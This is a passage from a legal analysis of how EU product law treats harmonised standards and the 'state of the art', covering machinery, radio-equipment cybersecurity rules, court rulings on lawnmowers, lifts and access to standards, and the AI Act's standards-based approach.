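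Sweden did make some allowance for cost, but through the principle of proportionality. Considering the severity of the risks and the cost of withdrawal, it required Brunswick to widen the walkways only on new machines, not on those already in use. Some workers could therefore go on using 190 mm walkways that the authorities had found unsafe.

### The wording of the new Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* is due to replace the Directive on 20 January 2027. Its General Principle 3 is almost identical to the Directive's, and its recital 49 repeats the substance of the Directive's recital 14. Many of the changes concern digital technology, including machinery whose behaviour changes through machine learning.

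The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024), which concerns standards for the new Regulation, uses a different formula. Under the draft, anyone applying the requirements must consider "current practice at the time of design and manufacture" as well as the state of the art, and must allow for technical and economic considerations, provided these are consistent with a high degree of protection. The draft attributes this formula to Article 8 of the Regulation, but the enacted Article 8 contains no such wording. "Current practice" would have helped a manufacturer in Brunswick's position, which could point to how its competitors build. But the condition about a high degree of protection would have made it harder to plead cost.

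Two changes in the enacted text favour stricter protection. The Directive's first general principle required manufacturers to eliminate hazards or "reduce" the risks, while the Regulation requires them to eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, "minimise all relevant risks". Article 10(4) also requires manufacturers of machines in series production to take adequate account of changes in the standards or specifications they rely on. This gives some legal backing to the Guide's view that manufacturers must upgrade old designs. However, the duty arises only when a standard or specification changes, and a better technique may reach the market years before any such document mentions it.

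### Does the limit excuse unsafe machines?

On paper, the limit gives a manufacturer little excuse for not using a better technique once it is on sale. Manufacturers must, for example, reduce the risks from noise "to the lowest level", taking account of technical progress and the available means, and authorities may check compliance by comparing a machine's emissions with those of similar machines. A firm whose machine is much louder than its rivals' would struggle to show that nothing quieter was possible.

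Enforcement is weaker in practice. For most kinds of machinery, the manufacturer carries out its own conformity assessment, so it makes the first decision about which objectives cannot be met, and that decision may go unquestioned until an inspector visits. In the Brunswick case, more than five years passed between the Swedish ban and the Commission's decision, which obliged the other member states to act. The judgment on appeal came almost ten years after the ban.

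The limit also moves only when somebody develops a better technique and brings it to market. Machinery law does not require manufacturers to develop one. If an industry had only a few firms and all of them invested little in safety, each could truthfully say that nothing better was available. Standards might not correct this, since manufacturers take part in the consensus on which they are based. The rule is therefore better at spreading known improvements through an industry than at producing new ones.

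### When no known technique makes a machine safe

General Principle 3 covers machines that fall short of an objective, but it does not specify how far short is too far. Suppose a manufacturer uses the best techniques available to approach the objective as closely as it can, and its machine still maims one operator in a hundred each year. The principle does not settle whether the manufacturer may sell that machine.

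Arguably, a machine may be sold even if it remains dangerous. General Principle 3 sets no minimum level of safety, and some of the detailed requirements accept that danger will remain. Where operators have to work close to moving parts, EU law requires guards over the sections not in use and adjustable guards over the rest. The manufacturer must then tell users about the remaining risks and any training or protective equipment they need, and portable chainsaws are sold on this basis.

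The argument against treating the state of the art as a limit relies on Article 4(1) of the Directive, under which member states may admit only machinery that satisfies the Directive "and does not endanger" people's health and safety. The second condition would be redundant if every machine that met the first also met the second. Recital 13 also provides for restrictions on whole types of machinery because of "their technical characteristics", even where no standard is at fault. But Article 4(1) cannot require the absence of all danger, because then nobody could sell a chainsaw, so somebody still has to decide how much danger is tolerable.

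Article 8 of the new Regulation requires only that machinery meet the essential requirements. The idea that machinery must not endanger people remains in a recital. Under EU law, a member state can also restrict a machine that complies with the Regulation but still presents a risk, and the Commission then decides whether the restriction was justified. Categories of machinery with a serious inherent risk can move to a stricter assessment procedure, for instance if serious accidents keep recurring or if methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are uncertain. An outside assessor can check whether the manufacturer has made good use of existing techniques, but this does not help if those techniques are inadequate.

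Neither law sets a threshold for deciding whether a manufacturer may sell a machine that is as safe as anyone can make it but still dangerous. National authorities and the Commission would have to decide case by case. The courts did not have to settle the question in *Brunswick*, because they did not accept that a wider walkway was beyond the state of the art.

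## Radio equipment: when the cited standard decides the route to market

If makers of phones, routers and other radio equipment have not applied cited standards, they may have to involve a notified body instead of assessing a product themselves. Applying those standards therefore matters much more to them than the meaning of "state of the art", which medical-device and machinery manufacturers have good reason to argue about.

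### The rules in the Radio Equipment Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/53/EU* (2014), usually called the Radio Equipment Directive, covers most electrical products that deliberately send or receive radio waves. Under Article 3, they must all protect health, safety and property, and use the radio spectrum efficiently to avoid harmful interference. They must also be electromagnetically compatible, meaning they neither disturb other equipment too much nor fail when it disturbs them. Article 3(3) adds nine requirements on subjects such as privacy, fraud and access to emergency services. Each applies only to the kinds of equipment that the Commission specifies in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

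Article 16 contains the usual presumption of conformity for products that follow cited standards. Under Article 17, those standards also affect whether a manufacturer can assess its own product. A manufacturer can assess safety and electromagnetic compatibility itself, whatever standards it uses. It can assess the use of spectrum and the nine additional requirements itself only if it has applied cited standards in full. Otherwise, including when no such standards exist, it needs a notified body.

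This is a stronger incentive to follow the standard than the presumption of conformity alone. A firm with its own solution must get approval from a notified body before it can sell the product, even if that solution is safer than the one in the standard. If the standards bodies are late, every manufacturer subject to the requirement needs that approval.

The manufacturer can then choose between two procedures. In an EU-type examination, the notified body reviews the technical design on paper, without examining a device, and issues a certificate if the design meets the requirements. The manufacturer then declares that its products match the certified design. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing, audits it periodically and may visit unannounced.

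Legislators made a standard compulsory for charging. Phones, tablets, headphones and similar devices with wired charging must have a USB-C socket that matches a particular edition of a European standard. A manufacturer cannot fit another connector and argue that it works just as well. The Commission has to amend the law to adopt a newer edition, as it did in 2023.

### Where the state of the art comes in

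Article 3 invokes the "state of the art" only indirectly, by referring to the law on electromagnetic compatibility, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/30/EU* (2014). Annex I of that law requires manufacturers to design and make equipment, "having regard to the state of the art", so that it does not stop radios and other equipment from working as intended and can tolerate the disturbance to be expected in its intended use. The phrase could mean that manufacturers must use current techniques or, as in machinery law, that they need not achieve more than current techniques allow. The route to market is the same either way, because manufacturers can always assess electromagnetic compatibility themselves.

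The phrase also appears in recital 10 of the Radio Equipment Directive, which states that transmitters should limit unwanted emissions to a level that avoids harmful interference "according to the state of the art". Article 3(2), the binding provision on interference, omits the phrase.

The clearest duty falls on notified bodies. After a notified body certifies a design by EU-type examination, it must follow changes in the "generally acknowledged state of the art" that indicate the design may no longer comply. It must decide whether these changes need further investigation and, if so, tell the manufacturer. The annex on full quality assurance contains no such duty, and a self-assessed product has no notified body to perform it.

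A self-assessing manufacturer must take adequate account of changes in the standards it relies on, and each new unit it sells must still meet the essential requirements. If attackers find a way around a safeguard before the standards bodies react, the market surveillance authorities are the only ones outside the firm responsible for noticing. A product that departs from the standard may therefore get closer attention after approval than one that follows it.

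### The cybersecurity rules and the wait for standards

Three of the nine additional requirements concern cybersecurity, and none of them mentions the state of the art. Equipment must not harm networks or misuse their resources, must contain safeguards for personal data and privacy, and must support features that protect against fraud. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022) specified which products these requirements cover:

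| Requirement | Equipment covered |
|---|---|
| Networks | Anything that can communicate over the internet, directly or through another device |
| Privacy | Internet-connected equipment, and toys, childcare products and wearables even if they work offline, where these can process personal, traffic or location data |
| Fraud | Internet-connected equipment that lets users transfer money or virtual currency |

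Medical devices are exempt from all three, because their own regulations cover the associated risks. The Commission was concerned about devices with cameras, microphones and other sensors, which can record children at play or a user's heart rate and sleeping habits. It gave the example of a device whose advanced settings can be reached with a default password.

The Commission adopted the rules in October 2021 and planned to apply them from 1 August 2024. In August 2022 it asked CEN and CENELEC to write the supporting standards by 30 September 2023. They asked for at least nine more months, because the subject was complex and these were the first harmonised standards on it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) postponed the rules' starting date to 1 August 2025. The Commission said complying without harmonised standards would be "very cumbersome".

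The EU thus postponed binding requirements by a year to wait for voluntary standards. Article 17 helps explain the delay, because without cited standards the makers of every connected phone, toy and watch would have needed a notified body.

### Four restrictions on EN 18031

CEN and CENELEC responded with the EN 18031 series of 2024. Part 1 covers networks, part 2 privacy and part 3 fraud. The Commission cited all three parts in January 2025, six months before the requirements applied, but with restrictions. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) gives the reasons for the restrictions, and the Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* explains what they mean for manufacturers.

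One restriction applies to the sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" in all three parts. These sections explain why a risk matters or give examples of how to reduce it, but they set no specifications, so they give no presumption of conformity. This restriction does not require any manufacturer to use a notified body. It does show that much of a standard's text may be explanation, which cannot be used to check a product.

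The restriction on passwords also applies to all three parts. The clauses on default passwords allow a manufacturer to let users choose not to set or use a password. The Commission concluded that this option would leave authentication risks, such as a stranger logging in, not properly addressed. A manufacturer could therefore follow every clause and still break the law. The restriction removes the presumption of conformity only from products that let users go without a password.

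A similar problem arose with toys and childcare equipment. Part 2 allows several models of access control, including role-based control, in which a person's rights depend on their assigned role. The Commission found that some of these models might not be compatible with parental or guardian control. The drafters seem to have used general categories from computer security without checking that each one suited products for children. A product loses the presumption only if it does not ensure parental or guardian control.

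The restriction on software updates in part 3 is stricter. The standard lets manufacturers secure updates with digital signatures, secure communication, access control or some other method. The Commission decided that none of these methods was sufficient alone for equipment that handles financial assets, so it withdrew the presumption of conformity for the whole clause. According to the guidance, any manufacturer whose product falls under the clause must go to a notified body. Even a firm that avoids the weakness the Commission identified, by combining several methods, cannot assess its own product against the fraud requirement.

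These gaps bear on the Commission's general assumption that harmonised standards reflect the state of the art. EN 18031 was new, so its age cannot explain them, and the Commission had raised the danger of default passwords before drafting began. Perhaps the drafters allowed users to skip the password because many products on sale already did. In that case, common practice fell short of the law. The Commission caught the problems before it cited the standards, but it solved them only by narrowing the presumption of conformity. The restrictions were still in place in December 2025, according to IBF Solutions' *Radio Equipment Directive 2014/53/EU summary list of harmonised standards*.

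### Two baby monitors

Suppose two firms each sell a baby monitor whose video parents watch through a phone app. Both monitors connect to the internet and process personal data, so they must meet the requirements on networks and privacy. Neither handles payments, so part 3 of EN 18031 is irrelevant.

One firm's monitor shows no pictures until a parent has set a password, and the parent decides who else may watch. The firm applies parts 1 and 2 in full and also uses cited standards for the radio spectrum. It can therefore assess the whole product itself and affix the CE mark, without an outside body having to examine the product before it goes on sale. It must keep the technical file for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

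The rival monitor is identical except that parents can skip the password screen. Its maker also follows EN 18031, which allows skipping, but loses the presumption of conformity for both requirements. The cheapest remedy is to remove the option to skip, after which the maker can carry out its own assessment of the monitor.

If the firm wants to keep the option, it needs a notified body. For an EU-type examination, it would submit its technical file, a risk analysis and evidence that some other safeguard works, such as a pairing process that requires the parent to hold the phone against the camera. The notified body could accept this in principle, because the restriction only removes the presumption of conformity and doesn't ban the design. But the Commission has already said that the option leaves the risks unaddressed, so the evidence would have to be strong. The firm would also need further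 approval for any later change that might affect conformity, possibly including some software updates. Shoppers would probably not notice the difference, because a notified body's number appears beside the CE mark only under full quality assurance.

The Commission's guidance allows self-assessment only where the restrictions do not affect the product. The firm might argue that it can assess the monitor itself anyway, because the test in Article 17 is whether a manufacturer has applied cited standards, and it has. The Commission's reading makes better sense of the system, because otherwise a firm could itself approve the design the Commission had objected to. However, the guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

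### The Cyber Resilience Act

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals these rules from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. The Act's requirements include everything in the three older ones. Equipment that manufacturers place on the market between 1 August 2025 and 10 December 2027 stays subject to the old rules.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include software as well as devices. It regulates more of what happens after sale than the Directive does. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter, and update their risk assessments as appropriate during that period. Since 11 September 2026 they have also had to give warning of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning about it (The Brussels Times,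 *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). A product that is also a high-risk AI system can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary level of protection.

The Act uses the phrase "state of the art", which the three older requirements do not. Annex I requires products to protect the confidentiality of data, for example by encrypting it "by state of the art mechanisms". The phrase describes one method of protection, not the product's overall level of security. If it means accepted good practice, as it usually does for medical devices, widely recommended encryption methods would be enough.

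Cited standards will still affect the route to market for products that the Act classes as "important", including baby monitors. For these products, a manufacturer without a cited standard will probably need a notified body, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

Those standards are arriving slowly. cyberresilienceact.eu's *Where the CRA stands today* puts the Commission's request at around 41 standards, 15 of them general and the rest for particular products. In August 2026 ETSI opened 17 product drafts to public comment. The Commission had not yet cited any standards under the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 13 August 2026, ETSI Opened the Public Enquiry* (2026). The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced that CEN and CENELEC had published the first one on 18 November, covering general principles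 for managing cybersecurity over a product's life. Publication alone gives no presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists further standards as due on 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the Act applies in full, and the Commission would still have to assess and cite them.

### Cost and notified-body capacity

Manufacturers object that they bear the cost when standards are late or flawed. Notified bodies charge fees and take time, and if there are too few of them, a firm with a secure product may have to wait to sell it. Small firms are the most exposed. CADE's *EU extends cybersecurity deadline for wireless devices* notes that they may lack in-house regulatory expertise and stand to gain most from clear standards.

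When the Commission consulted on the one-year delay, 36 of the 45 responses came from industry, and some respondents asked for a longer one. By the time the Commission issued its guidance on EN 18031, 24 notified bodies were competent to assess cybersecurity under the Directive. It is hard to tell how serious the problem was, because the number of bodies does not measure how many products they could handle or how long firms would wait, and the Commission's memorandum on the delay contains no cost estimates.

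In that memorandum, the European Commission replied that the delay met the standards bodies' request and that nothing justified a longer one. Once the standards existed, manufacturers could assess their own products, and notified bodies could use the standards as a benchmark. The Commission gave much the same answer to respondents who wanted the rules sooner because insecure devices were already on sale. When some laboratories said they were ready, the Commission replied that manufacturers were free to comply early.

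The Commission's answer works for the maker of the baby monitor, who can avoid a notified body by requiring a password. It does not help makers of payment devices covered by the restriction on updates, who need a notified body whatever they do. It also depends on standards being ready on time. For the Cyber Resilience Act, legislators have tried to increase assessment capacity early. Member states have been able to designate notified bodies since June 2026, and under the Commission's timetable there should be enough of them by 11 December 2026. If the standards are late again, those bodies will have more products to assess, unless the EU postpones the rules again. The last postponement gave manufacturers another year to sell new devices that did not meet the cybersecurity requirements.

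## Who has the last word, the law or the standard: what the courts decided

Manufacturers and authorities often disagree about whether a cited standard settles what the state of the art is. The EU courts have mostly taken the view that it does not, but they did so by deciding who has to prove what, without defining the state of the art. On this view, both sides can argue from the essential requirements. An authority can find a product unsafe even though it follows the standard, and a manufacturer can show that a design that departs from the standard is just as safe. If the standard settled the question, a product would be good enough if and only if it followed the standard.

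### A lawnmower built to the older edition

In April 2013 Latvia's consumer authority obtained several Stiga Collector 35 EL electric lawnmowers, made by GGP Italy, during a joint inspection campaign by European authorities. A Slovenian institute tested one and measured 87 mm between the blade and the rear wall of the casing. The 2010 edition of the European standard for such mowers required at least 120 mm.

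GGP had relied on the 2006 edition, which set no minimum distance. The law required only that guards be "at an adequate distance from the danger zone". Latvia argued that the 2006 edition no longer counted, and that the 2010 edition, though more demanding, represented the "state of the art". GGP withdrew the mower from sale. In June 2015 the Commission found Latvia's action justified, and Sweden then announced that nobody could sell or use the machine.

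GGP challenged the Commission's decision, and the General Court annulled it in *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017). The case depended on when the older edition had stopped giving a presumption of conformity. The Commission had cited that edition under an earlier machinery directive, which the EU replaced on 29 December 2009, and argued that the citation did not carry over to the new directive. On that view, mower makers had no cited standard for about 15 months, until the Commission cited the 2010 edition on 8 April 2011.

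The Court estimated what this would have meant for machinery as a whole. The last list of cited standards under the old directive filled 57 pages, while the list published as the new one took effect filled 37. At about ten standards a page, manufacturers would have lost the use of some 200. The Court noted that the other ways of showing conformity were more onerous, and it considered such a loss incompatible with the important role of standards under both directives.

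The judgment rested mainly on legal certainty. A citation is a legal act that applies to everyone, so the Commission must end it openly. Under the only relevant notice in the Official Journal, the presumption from a superseded edition generally ends on the withdrawal date set by the standards body. CENELEC had set that date at 1 September 2013. GGP said it had stopped making these mowers by then, so the presumption covered its product.

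Latvia may well have been right about the state of the art, but the Court did not need to decide this, because the older edition kept its legal effect until the withdrawal date. The Court also did not find that 87 mm was a safe distance. It said that Latvia and the Commission could still have acted against a mower that followed the 2006 edition if they had proved that it failed an essential requirement. Measuring the mower against the newer edition did not prove this. A test showing that a user's foot could reach the blade might have, as might the drafters' reasons for choosing 120 mm, but the Court did not discuss what evidence would be enough.

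The Commission then had to reconsider the ban. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1892* (2018), it noted that Latvia had assessed the mower only against the 2010 edition and could not show that GGP had misapplied the 2006 one. It found the ban unjustified on 3 December 2018, five years after Latvia imposed it.

According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, when the Commission cites standards under a law that replaces an older one, it now systematically includes provisions on repealing the earlier citations. This removes the uncertainty that helped GGP, but a new law can still apply before its standards are ready.

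### A lift with half the headroom

The Spanish lift maker Orona deliberately departed from a cited standard, EN 81-1. Technicians sometimes work on the roof of a lift car, where the car could crush them against the ceiling of the shaft. EU law required "free space or refuge" beyond the car's highest and lowest positions. The standard called for 1 m between the roof and the ceiling, but Orona's M33v3 model guaranteed only 0.5 m.

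Orona made up for this with other safeguards. A switch cut off normal operation when someone stepped onto the roof. During an inspection, a limit switch stopped the car 1.8 m below the ceiling, and if that failed, another stopped it at 1 m. The brake had two circuits, each strong enough to stop the car alone. The space left for a technician to lie in was 0.5 m high, 0.7 m wide and 1 m long, larger than the minimum block in the standard. The notified body Liftinstituut certified the design in 2012 as at least as safe as a lift that followed EN 81-1.

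Germany banned the model in November 2015. The German authority regarded the standards as the state of the art and did not accept that Orona's measures were equivalent. It argued that the safeguards made an accident less likely, but that the smaller space made serious injury more likely if one happened, because a technician needs longer to lie down than to crouch. It later added that, under the law, designs that remove a risk take priority over those that only make it less probable.

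In *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/534* (2021), the European Commission compared how the two designs would behave in the same emergency. It found that the space in Orona's lift could shrink to 0.5 m only if the whole brake failed, in which case an empty car would accelerate upwards. Liftinstituut had calculated that, in a lift with a rated speed of 1 m/s, an uncontrolled run of only 4 m would give the car enough speed to cover the full metre of headroom. In either lift, the car would probably crush anyone on the roof, however quickly they got down. The extra half-metre therefore made no practical difference, and Orona's brake was less likely to fail, as the German authority accepted.

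An independent expert hired by the Commission had reached the same conclusion in 2018. The expert judged that Orona's measures provided a level of safety "significantly superior" to that of the standard if the lift was maintained as intended, and at least as high even if technicians deliberately ignored the instructions. The Commission ruled in March 2021 that the ban was not justified.

Germany had a reasonable point about design, because empty space still protects people when electronics fail. The Commission replied that Germany had not relied on this principle in the ban itself, and that the headroom in a standard lift offers little protection if the brake fails. Much of the evidence came from Orona, its notified body and a study Orona commissioned, which tested only male maintenance workers. The independent report is therefore important to the Commission's case.

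The Commission asked whether the lift was at least as safe as one built to the cited standard, not whether it was free of risk. For this comparison, it used the standard that gave a presumption of conformity when the lift went on the market. Under that approach, a stricter standard published later would not count against Orona.

This was the Commission's own application of the law, and the General Court dealt with the dispute separately in Case T-349/21 in 2023. The right to use an alternative does not depend on the Orona decision. In the lawnmower case, the General Court said that following a cited standard is only one way of showing conformity. In *Brunswick*, the bowling-machine case, the Court of Justice of the European Union also accepted that a manufacturer may use another solution if it proves that the solution provides the same level of safety.

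### Standards as part of EU law

*James Elliott* (Case C-613/14) began as a dispute over crushed rock that Irish Asphalt supplied to James Elliott Construction for a youth centre in Dublin. The building's floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder blamed pyrite, a mineral in the rock that can make it swell. The contract required the rock to meet an Irish standard based on a harmonised European one. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard, given that a private organisation had written it.

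In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. Private bodies write the standard, but the Commission requests it, supervises the process and publishes the reference that gives it legal effect.

The judgment gave the courts the final say on what a cited standard means, even if its drafters disagree. The Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided, under ordinary sales law, whether the rock was of merchantable quality. A supplier can therefore benefit from the presumption for regulatory purposes and still lose a case brought by a customer.

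The Court added another limit in *Anstar* (2017), a case about steel fixings set in concrete. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's summary, a harmonised standard cannot be interpreted as covering more than the Commission's request for it. Technical committees therefore cannot extend the law's reach by writing a standard with a wider scope.

Lawyers disagree about what follows from calling standards "part of EU law". *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* contains a narrow reading, on which the phrase concerns only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts, so *James Elliott* gives the Commission no general reason to treat standards as legislation. The phrase did come from a case of that kind, but the EU courts have since used the judgment in other kinds of case. The General Court relied on it in GGP's action against the Commission,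 when it treated citations as legal acts that firms can challenge. The narrow reading became harder to defend in 2024, when the Court of Justice gave the legal effects of standards as a reason for public access to them.

### Tighter checks on standards

If a cited standard is part of EU law, the Commission has some responsibility for its content. The Medical Device Coordination Group reads *James Elliott* as requiring the Commission to assess thoroughly whether each standard meets the legislation and the standardisation request. The Commission changed its internal procedures after the judgment and, because of it, now cites standards through formal decisions.

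These decisions give reasons for accepting or limiting each standard. In a decision on machinery, for example, the European Commission (2025) found that 16 of the standards it had checked against its request satisfied the safety objectives they aimed to cover. It carried out the assessment "together with CEN and Cenelec", which had written the standards. The checks are therefore not fully independent of the drafters, although the Commission takes the final decision.

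The European Round Table for Industry (ERT), a group of heads of major European companies, thinks the Commission read the 2016 judgment too broadly. ERT's *Elevation & harmonisation* argues that the Commission now insists that standards contain only what is needed to comply with EU law. Its example is EN 81-20, the main current standard for lifts, which also covers matters such as the strength of shaft walls, fire safety and the ventilation of machinery spaces.

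According to ERT, taking these details out of the standard would encourage member states to fill the gaps with their own rules. Denmark already requires especially bright lighting where lift equipment is installed, and the Czech Republic requires a particular type of wiring for controllers in evacuation routes. A manufacturer might then have to make several versions of the same lift. ERT also says that about 90% of new lifts worldwide follow EN 81-20, and that countries outside the EU would stop adopting it if it no longer represented the state of the art.

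In the *Evaluation of the Lifts Directive 2014/33/EU* (2026), the Commission replied to similar arguments from lift installers. It said that building codes are a national matter, so a standard cited under EU lift law cannot include provisions on buildings. The standards bodies may put these provisions in a separate, uncited standard, and member states may refer to it in their building codes. This is a strong legal answer, but the practical risk remains because each member state can choose whether to use the separate standard.

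The dispute also affects how much of the state of the art a cited standard can represent. If drafters may include only what the law requires, the standard will describe less of what competent lift makers do. It could then be a more reliable guide to legal compliance, though less useful for learning good practice.

Manufacturers also complain that the tighter checks have slowed citation. It is hard to tell how much of the delay the checks cause. In the European Commission's consultation on lifts, a little over half of respondents were concerned about the length and complexity of standardisation, but that process includes years of drafting as well as the Commission's assessment.

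### Who can read the standards

CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards, which is awkward if those standards are part of EU law. The Court of Justice first considered the problem in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), a case about cigarettes. EU law limits tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide and requires laboratories to measure them using ISO standards. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that the method understated what smokers inhale, because their fingers and lips cover tiny ventilation holes in the filter. It also pointed out that the EU had made the standards mandatory without publishing them in the Official Journal.

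The Court upheld the law. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's summary, legislators may make a standard mandatory by referring to it, and authorities can enforce it against companies that have access to the official text through the national standards bodies, but not against the general public, who have no published text to consult. Cited standards differ in that they remain voluntary, but they raise the same question of whether people can be expected to pay to read the rules.

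Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had raised that question directly in 2018 by asking the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety, mainly concerning chemistry sets. The Commission refused, and in July 2021 the General Court upheld the refusal. The court accepted that cited standards were part of EU law, but distinguished them from legislation and found that nobody had shown that copyright could not protect them. Kamara (2022), in *General Court EU*, summed up the result as commercial interests blocking the right of access.

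The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024 (Case C-588/21 P) and annulled the Commission's refusal to disclose the standards. According to the Court's press release, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards "form part of EU law owing to their legal effects". A parent or a rival manufacturer cannot check whether a chemistry set deserves the presumption of conformity without reading the relevant standard.

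The Court left copyright in standards in place, although its Advocate General, who advises the judges, had proposed excluding harmonised standards from protection. CEN and CENELEC (2024) welcomed that the Court had not followed that argument. The ruling concerns requests for documents held by the Commission, so it did not in itself require the standards bodies to give their texts away. But it does threaten their income, because customers have less reason to buy a document they can get for free.

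In December 2024 ISO and IEC, whose texts make up much of many European standards, went to the General Court to challenge the Commission's release of standards containing their material. The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation law would guarantee free access.

### What a cited standard settles

A manufacturer can rely on a cited standard only until the presumption of conformity ends, but the presumption can continue after the standard has fallen behind the state of the art. In the lawnmower case, the two editions of the standard overlapped for almost 29 months. If the newer edition represented the state of the art, as Latvia argued, GGP sold mowers that fell below that level but were still presumed to conform.

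There is a good reason to allow this. As GGP argued, manufacturers could not adapt their products and tools overnight when the new edition was cited. But some users then get a product with less protection than the newer standard would have given them. How much this matters depends on what changed between the editions.

An authority that does not want to wait must test the product against the essential requirements, which is harder than checking a number in a standard. Latvia needed only one measurement to show that the mower missed the 120 mm minimum, but it would have needed evidence about how people use mowers and how they get hurt to show that 87 mm was not an "adequate distance". Smaller authorities may not have the money or expertise for that, so the standard can decide most cases in practice even though the law has the last word.

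For a manufacturer with its own design, the cited standard is the obvious benchmark. Orona succeeded because it could compare its lift with EN 81-1 failure by failure. Such a comparison is possible when the dangers are well understood and the standard sets measurable safeguards. If a standard consists mostly of procedures, or lets the manufacturer set the important limits, it is much less clear what an alternative must match.

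The gap between standards and current practice may be small in a mature industry. In the European Commission's survey on lifts, 60 of 74 respondents said the cited standards adequately reflected the state of the art and did not favour particular technologies. Many of those consulted make, install or certify lifts and have a stake in the existing system. Even so, some stakeholders said international standards had dealt with developments in electronics sooner than European ones had.

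## The case for regulating AI through product standards

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates high-risk AI systems in much the same way as earlier laws regulate lifts and radio equipment, with essential requirements, harmonised standards and a CE mark. The EU could have chosen another model. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU's earlier digital laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, followed a different model.

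An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law on that product requires an outside assessment. Or it may serve one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Legislators have postponed the rules for both groups. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), certain high-risk systems must comply from December 2027, and those built into regulated products from August 2028. Most duties fall on the "provider", the firm that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a "deployer".

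### The arguments in its favour

The best argument for the Act is probably its breadth. No EU law on machinery or medical devices covers software that ranks job applicants, so without the Act no product law would require anyone to check that software before sale. Its developer now has to meet the same requirements on data, record-keeping and human oversight as the developer of software that reads medical scans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act and describes the aim as "a consistent and high level of protection". A firm that sells one ranking program to both employers and universities also has only one set of requirements to prepare for.

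The drawback is that some products now fall under two laws. The amendment allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where a product's own law already gives equivalent protection. It also calls for new standards to help firms comply with both laws at once.

Another advantage is that technical details can change without new legislation. After the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, before adopting it, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records. If the 2021 proposal had prescribed test methods, some would probably have been out of date before anyone had to use them. The Act instead requires systems to be robust and leaves the tests to standards, which CEN and CENELEC can revise. This advantage depends on the standards bodies working quickly, but they took more than three years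 from the Commission's first request, in May 2023, to produce a standard that the Commission could cite.

Legal certainty matters a great deal under the AI Act because its requirements are open-ended. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but a developer can't tell from that whether a 3% error rate is low enough. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission argues that cited standards will give providers a clear path to compliance and reduce the risk of legal challenges, since authorities will have to disprove conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) adds that standards turn regulation into "usable engineering practice".

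Small firms arguably gain most from this, since few of them can pay lawyers to work out what "appropriate" means. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) makes a similar argument about fair competition, and obliges CEN and CENELEC to consider the costs to small and medium-sized firms. Legislators evidently doubted that this would be enough. The Act originally let only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, meet the quality management duty in a simplified way. The 2026 amendment extends this option to all small and medium-sized firms.

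### The requirements and the state of the art

Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements for the system itself. Article 17 adds a duty on the provider to run a quality management system, meaning a documented set of procedures for developing, testing and monitoring its products. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects to support these articles and the rules on conformity assessment in Article 43:

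| Article | What the provider must do | Subject of the requested standards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Risk management |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | Governance and quality of datasets |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation that shows compliance | No separate subject; other standards must cover it, particularly the one on quality management |
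| 12 | Make the system log events automatically | Record-keeping |
| 13 | Give deployers the information they need to use the system properly | Transparency |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can monitor and override it | Human oversight |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy; robustness; cybersecurity (three subjects) |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | Quality management, including monitoring after sale |
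| 43 | Assess conformity before sale | Conformity assessment |

Under Article 8, providers must take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies" when meeting the requirements for the system. The Act does not define "state of the art", but the European Commission's standardisation request does. The Commission's definition, which largely matches the one used for medical devices, is a "developed stage of technical capability" that is "accepted as good practice in technology". The term "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage" or research that is not technologically mature enough.

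The two definitions differ on how advanced a technique providers may have to use. Under the medical definition, the state of the art need not be the most technologically advanced solution. The Commission's text for AI excludes only experimental or immature research, so a reliable but little-used technique could count as the state of the art if the field accepts it as good practice. In this respect the AI definition is closer to the Commission's guidance on machinery, under which manufacturers need not use techniques still at the research stage.

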